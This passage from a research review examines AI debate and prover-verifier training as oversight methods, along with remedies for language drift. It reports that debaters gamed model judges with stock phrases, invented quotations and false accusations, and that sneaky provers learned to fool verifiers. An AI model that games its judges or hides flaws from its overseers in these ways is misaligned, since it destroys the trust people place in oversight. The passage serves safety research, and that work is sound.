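Speeches that win before a model judge will be clear to people only if the judge prefers roughly the same speeches that inform people. Agreement between two model judges, such as the correlation Arnesen and colleagues reported, cannot show that it does.

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to models as well as people. Without any instructions about what to believe, the five larger models ended with accuracies between 79% and 96%, well above the human 58%. But they had answered most questions correctly before the debates, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. When the researchers instructed the models to start from a true or false general belief, GPT-4o rose from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, while the others barely changed. Debate could also make small open models much less accurate. Gemma-3-4B, for example, fell from 72% to 48%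 without any instructed belief.

A judge that already knows the answer can be very accurate and still be a poor stand-in for someone who doesn't. It may side with the correct debater whether the speech explains the answer or merely asserts it, so debaters gain little by explaining. High judge accuracy, which usually counts in favor of a training setup, can therefore hide that the speeches are of no use to people. Training would reinforce each judge's preference between two speeches for the same answer, which the study did not examine.

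Khan and colleagues found a hint that people and models judge debaters differently. Their model judges rated a Claude 2.1 debater 139 Elo points above a GPT-3.5 debater, a large gap, yet human judges were about equally accurate with both. The researchers concluded that different things persuade people and models. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) is more encouraging. It compared ratings of debate speeches and found that larger models often agreed with people about individual speeches, though the models gave lower ratings, particularly to weak speeches. But people did not rate speeches by the latest models or speeches optimized against the model doing the rating. Agreement on ordinary speeches might not hold after a debater has trained for thousands of rounds, because training could favor speeches that the model rates higher than people would.

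Using a judge that agrees more closely with people would not remove the danger either. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' first version was trained on people's verdicts, and the arguments that fooled it also fooled people. When a judge shares people's weaknesses, debaters learn to exploit people instead of learning phrases that work only on a judge with peculiar preferences.

### Reading time, confidence and comprehension

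Accuracy does not measure how much time judges need to reach a verdict. In a pilot by Parrish and colleagues, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds to judge the first arguments and quotations and another 56 seconds for the rebuttals. That is quick, but the arguments were short, and the rebuttals did not make the judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues built the cost of time into their scoring. A judge's score was

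log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. One who continued twice and ended at 80% for the correct answer would score about −0.42. Confident mistakes are expensive, since giving the correct answer only 5% scores −4.3 before any charge for time.

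Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.20 in GPT-4's debates. On this measure, the judges who reached 78% accuracy with GPT-4 would have done better by reporting 50% at the start without reading the debate. The time penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but the example shows that judges can be fairly accurate overall even when debates waste their effort and leave some of them confidently wrong.

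People can become more confident without understanding more. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy slipped from 51% to 49%. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose with it. Confidence was also informative in Khan and colleagues' debates. Their judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% sure, and about two-thirds of judgments in debates without live questions were that confident. These debaters had not been trained with reinforcement learning to win debates, though. After Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions about stories, people more often accepted wrong arguments with complete confidence.

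People's sense of having learned something is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In the revised version of their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. They traced the AI's advantage over experts to how much information it could deliver quickly. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. Emphatic wording did not explain the advantage, since the AI used fewer intensifiers than the human persuaders. With people, many plausible specifics delivered quickly may be a greater risk than the capital letters and bold type that debaters learned to use on model judges.

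There is little direct evidence on how well people understand these debaters. Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled 4% of them, about one debate, as hard to follow even for an attentive judge. They attributed 8% of the wrong verdicts partly to rhetoric and style. In Khan and colleagues' debates, researchers labeled 9% of the wrong verdicts as involving a confusing debate. Far more often, in 67% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had contributed to the error by choosing poor quotations.

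These percentages suggest that confusion seldom caused mistakes, but they count only debates that people judged wrongly, so they leave out anyone who was confused and guessed correctly. The researchers also assigned the labels after reading the stories, which the judges had not read. Khan and colleagues' judges wrote explanations of their verdicts, and 75% of those surveyed found debates easier to judge than consultancies, but neither study reports a score for how well judges understood the arguments.

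### The missing human test

No published study appears to have had people judge debaters after long reinforcement learning to win debates. In reviewing earlier work, Carro and colleagues list three studies that trained models through debate, one each by Arnesen and colleagues, the MATS team and Google DeepMind. Models judged the debates in all three.

The table orders the experiments with people roughly by how strongly the arguments were optimized. The questions and conditions differ too much for the accuracies to show a trend.

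| Arguments that people judged | Optimization | Opponent | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Instructions only | Yes | 58% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Instructions and examples | Yes | 78% |
| Parrish and colleagues, hired writers | Bonuses for winning | Yes | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Leaderboards and feedback | Yes | 84% |
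| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 16 samples | Yes | 88% |
| Wen and colleagues, small models on stories | Reinforcement learning | No | 42% and 52% |

People have judged debaters after mild optimization and arguments from models trained by reinforcement learning without an opponent, but not debaters trained by reinforcement learning against an opponent. The good results with best-of-16 selection don't show whether people would understand such debaters, because selection rarely brings out habits that are very uncommon in the original model. The bad results from Wen and colleagues don't show this either, because their model never faced an opponent who could expose an invented quotation.

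In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's instructions allowed the judge to accept well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. A solution that leaves out those proofs may be clear to the judge and to a mathematician, but not to readers without that training.

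## Can rules and training choices keep arguments readable?

Developers can fix language drift one flaw at a time if it comes from a few separate flaws in the training setup. But if debaters respond to each repair by finding another way to persuade the judge without informing it, repairs only change the form of the drift. The table lists the main remedies and whether researchers have tried them while training debaters.

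| Remedy | What it mainly targets | Status in debate training |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty and imitation of human debates | Broken or very unusual language | Used, but effect on wording not measured |
| Seeded iterated learning | Broken language | Tested only on cooperating agents |
| Quotations checked by software | Invented evidence | Used, but effect not isolated |
| Length limits | Winning through volume | Tested |
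| An added rebuttal | Attacks that nobody answers | Tested |
| Simultaneous closing statements | Attacks adapted to the last reply | Used with assigned sides; only proposed for proposer and critic |
| Penalties for spurious critiques | Stock condemnations | Only proposed |
| Retraining the judge | Tricks the judge has already met | Tested with known answers, not with fresh human verdicts |
| Rotating judges | Phrases that work on one judge | Only proposed |
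| Training against a small verifier | Solutions that are hard to check | Tested on solutions, not debates |
| Prover-estimator debate | Obfuscated arguments | Theory only |

### Staying close to human language

A KL penalty makes it costly for a model to write in ways that its starting version rarely would. If the reward for a speech y is r(y) and the strength of the penalty is β, the best the model can do is to give each speech a probability proportional to

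π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the speech's probability under the starting model. Suppose a stock phrase adds 0.2 to the reward of any speech that contains it. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e², or about 7, so a phrase that appeared in 1% of speeches ends up in about 7%. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 22,000 and the phrase ends up in nearly every speech.

A strong penalty holds back rare wording and good habits equally. A relevant quotation that adds 0.2 to the reward gets the same factor of 7. Developers who want the debater to improve therefore have a reason to keep the penalty weak, but a weak penalty may not prevent even crude drift. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers, with the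 same KL penalty that OpenAI used by default for ChatGPT. The solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. The model had no judge to persuade in this run, so persuasion is not the only cause of unreadable text.

Imitating human debates gives the debater a readable style to start from. Arnesen and colleagues did this before self-play. But the imitation term they kept afterwards trained the model to imitate its own higher-scoring speeches, so it would preserve a rhetorical tic that helped a speech win.

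Researchers have also tested stronger ways to limit language drift in cooperating agents. In the French-to-English-to-German translation game of Lee and colleagues, the English score had fallen by more than half, to 12.4, when only the German earned a reward. An extra reward for fluent English, measured by a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, raised the score to 21.6. The researchers then added grounding, which ties words to something outside the text. Each sentence described a picture, and a retrieval model gave more reward to English messages that matched it. The English score was 23.7 with both rewards and 14.2 with grounding alone. The German improved as well, so these additions did not hurt performance.

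*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used the same game to test a method that needs neither pictures nor more human text. Each round starts by copying the current model, the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains briefly on the task and then writes a set of messages. The student learns to imitate these messages for a limited number of steps, then becomes the starting point for the next round. Regular patterns are quicker to learn than inconsistent ones, so stopping early tends to give the student the teacher's skill without all its strange wording. After most rounds, the student's English was more probable under an ordinary language model than the teacher's.

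Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning, the method Lu and colleagues proposed, raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. They also tried mixing imitation of human text into every training step. The English still drifted when they used little imitation, and using enough to stop the drift left the German score 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. When they stopped seeded iterated learning partway through and continued with ordinary training, the German score kept improving but the English score fell sharply, which shows that the method had held the drift back without removing its cause.

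Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that training with human text mixed in could collapse in its late stages, while seeded iterated learning left the model worse at predicting human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

Seeded iterated learning might not remove a debater's stock phrases. "Let us be absolutely clear" is regular, short and easy to imitate, so a student model would learn it within a few steps. The method should work better against broken grammar than against phrases like this.

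Anchoring a language model to ordinary text can't do much to prevent fluent deception, because ordinary text is full of it. People exaggerate, bluff and quote out of context in fluent English, so a model trained on their writing assigns such sentences high probability. In the story of the captain who abandoned her ship, "her log mentions a fuel leak" and "her log mentions a mutiny" are about equally normal sentences. A KL penalty would therefore penalize them about equally, and finding out which is true requires checking the log.

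### Checking claims by machine

In debates about stories, quotation checks provide that comparison, so an invented quotation loses most of its value. Kirchner and colleagues say that the arguments in earlier debates on QuALITY stories consisted mainly of verified quotations. If so, the checks may have done as much as the opponent to keep the speeches in those experiments readable. Arnesen and colleagues checked quotations throughout, so their results can't show what their debaters would have learned to write without the checks.

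Checking quotations against the source text takes little effort where it applies, and it would also have exposed the quotations that Google DeepMind's critic models invented. But software that matches words can't tell whether a passage supports the claim, so Anthropic's debater could use one genuine line as evidence about two different events.

Other claims can be checked directly. If a critic says that an input will break a program, software can run the program on that input. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical claims in the proof-checking language Lean, and keeping debate for claims that are harder to formalize. They also describe a dispute over a large software change, in which successive objections narrow the disagreement to which version of a library the company's system runs.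 A judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

### Limits and last words

Length limits have the clearest support of any rule, since Google DeepMind's training collapsed without one, but they leave critics too little room to explain a subtle error. In the translation game, where the first agent tended to repeat a word indefinitely, capping its messages slowed drift but did not stop it. The English score still fell by 6.0 points, compared with 10.2 without the cap. Adding a rebuttal made Google DeepMind's weakened judge more reliable, though the rebuttals were themselves full of accusations.

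To deal with their critic's last-turn attacks, the MATS researchers suggest having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, so that the critic can't tailor its final attack to the proposer's reply. But the critic could still hide the attack until the end, and the proposer would have to write its closing statement without having seen it. Preventing this would require a second rule, such as the ban on new arguments in the final speeches of American policy debate, and a judge that enforced it.

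Simultaneous speeches remove an advantage of timing but don't make what debaters say more honest. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters wrote their closing speeches without seeing each other's, and one still learned to falsely accuse its opponent of misquoting.

A proposal from 2020 would let either debater give up some reward in exchange for another turn. If both wanted one, the debater who gave up reward would be chosen at random. A proposer facing a false last-minute attack could then use another turn to answer it, and a critic would gain less from saving its attack for the end.

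### Penalizing false criticism

The MATS researchers also suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This addresses the critic's incentive directly, but in training, the judge who decides which critiques are spurious would be the same one the critic has been misleading.

In the invented example below, the critic earns 1 if its objection wins, loses 3 if the judge rules the objection spurious, and earns 0 if it concedes.

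| Critic's objection | Objection wins | Judge rules it spurious | Critic's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, early in training | 80% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Spurious, early in training | 30% | 40% | −0.9 |
| Genuine, after the proposer has learned to dismiss every objection | 50% | 40% | −0.7 |

At first, the penalty for spurious objections works as intended, since the critic gains only by raising genuine ones. But it also rewards the proposer for making every objection look spurious. If the proposer learns to do that, the critic does best by conceding even when it has found a real mistake, and the judge loses the help that debate was meant to provide. In Google DeepMind's runs, a proposer learned to call critiques "baseless" even without this penalty.

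Rewarding the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict would avoid this problem. But this requires known answers, and the critic trained this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* improved only slowly.

### Retraining and rotating judges

Training Anthropic's judge on correct answers stopped it from favoring the "at first glance" opening. For questions without known answers, the judge would have to learn from people's verdicts instead. Arnesen and colleagues tuned their judge on such verdicts, but only once, before their debaters began training against it. For the judge to keep up with the debaters, researchers would have to regularly collect people's verdicts on new speeches and tune it again.

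Collecting fresh human verdicts takes a lot of human time, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a judge trained on human verdicts can share people's weaknesses. Fresh verdicts would help most against phrases that mislead the model judge but not people.

Rotating judges would reduce the reward for the same phrases without new human labels. Suppose one of four judges gives 20 extra points of confidence to speeches that end with "Assessment complete", and the other three ignore the phrase. If training picks a judge at random for each debate, the phrase adds 5 points on average. A quotation that adds 10 points with every judge is then worth twice as much as the phrase, rather than half as much with the first judge alone. The Anthropic, New York University, MATS and Google DeepMind experiments each used one judge per training run, so they did not test this.

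Rotating judges has no effect on weaknesses they share. The MATS critics learned to condemn correct solutions with both Llama and Qwen as judges, so alternating between the two would probably not have stopped them. A more varied pool might include judge models from different companies and, occasionally, people.

A judge that debaters never trained against is useful for detecting drift. Arnesen and colleagues, for example, compared win rates under GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. But if researchers keep adjusting their rules until debaters do well with the second judge, they gradually optimize against that judge too, and it stops being useful.

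### Training against a small verifier

The best evidence that training can make a model's text easier for people to check comes from outside debate, in a study by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. They count a solution as legible if people accept it when it is right and aren't fooled by wrong solutions that look similar. In their method, the prover-verifier game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) predicts whether each is correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

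Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles, helpful and sneaky, depending on its instructions. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. In the next round, the verifier restarts from its original weights and trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles.

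The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average of its batch. The scores below are invented, but the rewards follow the rule in the study.

| Helpful prover's solution | Score relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong and convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.2 | −1 |

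A correct solution that the verifier can't follow does worse here than a mildly convincing wrong one. This strongly pushes the prover to write solutions that are easy to check, and it may also explain some of the method's loss of accuracy. For the sneaky prover, the signs in the first two rows are reversed.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. To check that this was not a side effect of the two roles sharing weights, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, while two of the three kinds of attack still beat smaller verifiers until the fifth. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), explains that each round of retraining made the previous exploit useless,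 so the prover had to find a different one. In this narrow setting, the training ended when the sneaky prover could no longer produce convincing wrong solutions.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on less optimized solutions. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, until they did as well as on the original model's solutions, which were modeled on human writing. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, but that finding is from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

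Training for legibility limited the gain in accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover improved about half as much as a model trained on correct answers alone.

The results depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover wrote filler. One solution to a problem about a father's age opens by repeatedly promising to define "some useful concepts", then gives the ages in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If the same holds in debate, using the strongest available model as the judge could improve verdicts but make arguments less readable.

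The way the prover was rewarded also mattered. One variant put being correct or incorrect as instructed ahead of being convincing. The helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of looking for errors. In another variant, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, much like a consultant whose judge is retrained after every round. The verifier became harder to fool, but people did not find the solutions significantly easier to judge. This result comes from the same flawed pilot, but it suggests that retraining a judge can make it harder to fool without making the text more readable.

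The method needs a known answer for every training problem, and the problems were easy, with fairly standard solutions. The verifier read one solution at a time, with no critic to point out errors. The closest equivalent for debaters would be to train them to write critiques that a small model can check against the solution, which is a different task from the one OpenAI studied.

### A separate model to explain the answer

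The legibility tax may arise because a model has to use the same text to solve a problem and to explain the solution. Solving the problem may require trying several approaches, but a reader wants only the one that worked. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to turn its work into a readable proof.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable, using small open models and grade-school mathematics. They first trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. A translator then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, with a penalty for changing the answer. A second, "sneaky" translator tried to make wrong answers convincing. The translated solutions kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and were correct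 on 56.9% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary way.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They saw the translations become shorter and better structured but did not test them on people. A faithful translator also has to present the solver's wrong answers. It lost reward in training for making those answers convincing, so the training again required an answer key.

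Debaters in the MATS and Google DeepMind experiments already reasoned privately before writing, so their critiques didn't have to serve as working notes. That removes one cause of unreadable text, but a critic that reasons privately can still exaggerate in its critique. A translator would help only if it were rewarded for being easy to check rather than for winning the debate.

### Removing the reward for obfuscated arguments

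An obfuscated argument is hard to check even when every sentence in it is clear. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and states for each range that it contains no factor. One of the ten statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If the rules require the honest debater to pick the false one, the dishonest debater will usually win.

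Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the opponent has to do. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, writes no rebuttal and only gives a probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. In simplified form, Alice's reward for saying that a probability p is too low is

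z − p

where z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Bob gets the opposite.

For the ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so whichever she picks has a 90% chance of being true. If she says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. Hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her, because she can gain from his uncertainty only if she knows where the flaw is.

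In the full game, people judge only the last round. Earlier rounds compare Bob's probability for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, and Alice earns reward for predicting the direction of any mismatch. The possible rewards grow with each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in a late round gains more than she lost in earlier ones. The main theorem shows that Bob can compete with Alice on average using similar computing effort, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts.

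The drawback is that honest provers can lose with correct arguments. Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies won't change what the majority found. A proof with 100 steps is more fragile, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. Bob can defeat such a proof by expressing slight doubt about every step. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

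These rules would also remove much of the language that drifted in the training experiments. An estimator that writes only numbers can't use capital letters, invent quotations or raise thirty objections. But a reader would see that Bob doubts a claim and not why, so the debate might be honest and still explain little. Alice still writes in sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that debaters might hide information in the wording of her claims, and that people might make systematic errors when they judge the last claim.

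The paper contains no experiments with language models. The MATS researchers chose unequal roles for their debaters partly because of this work, but they had their critic write prose.
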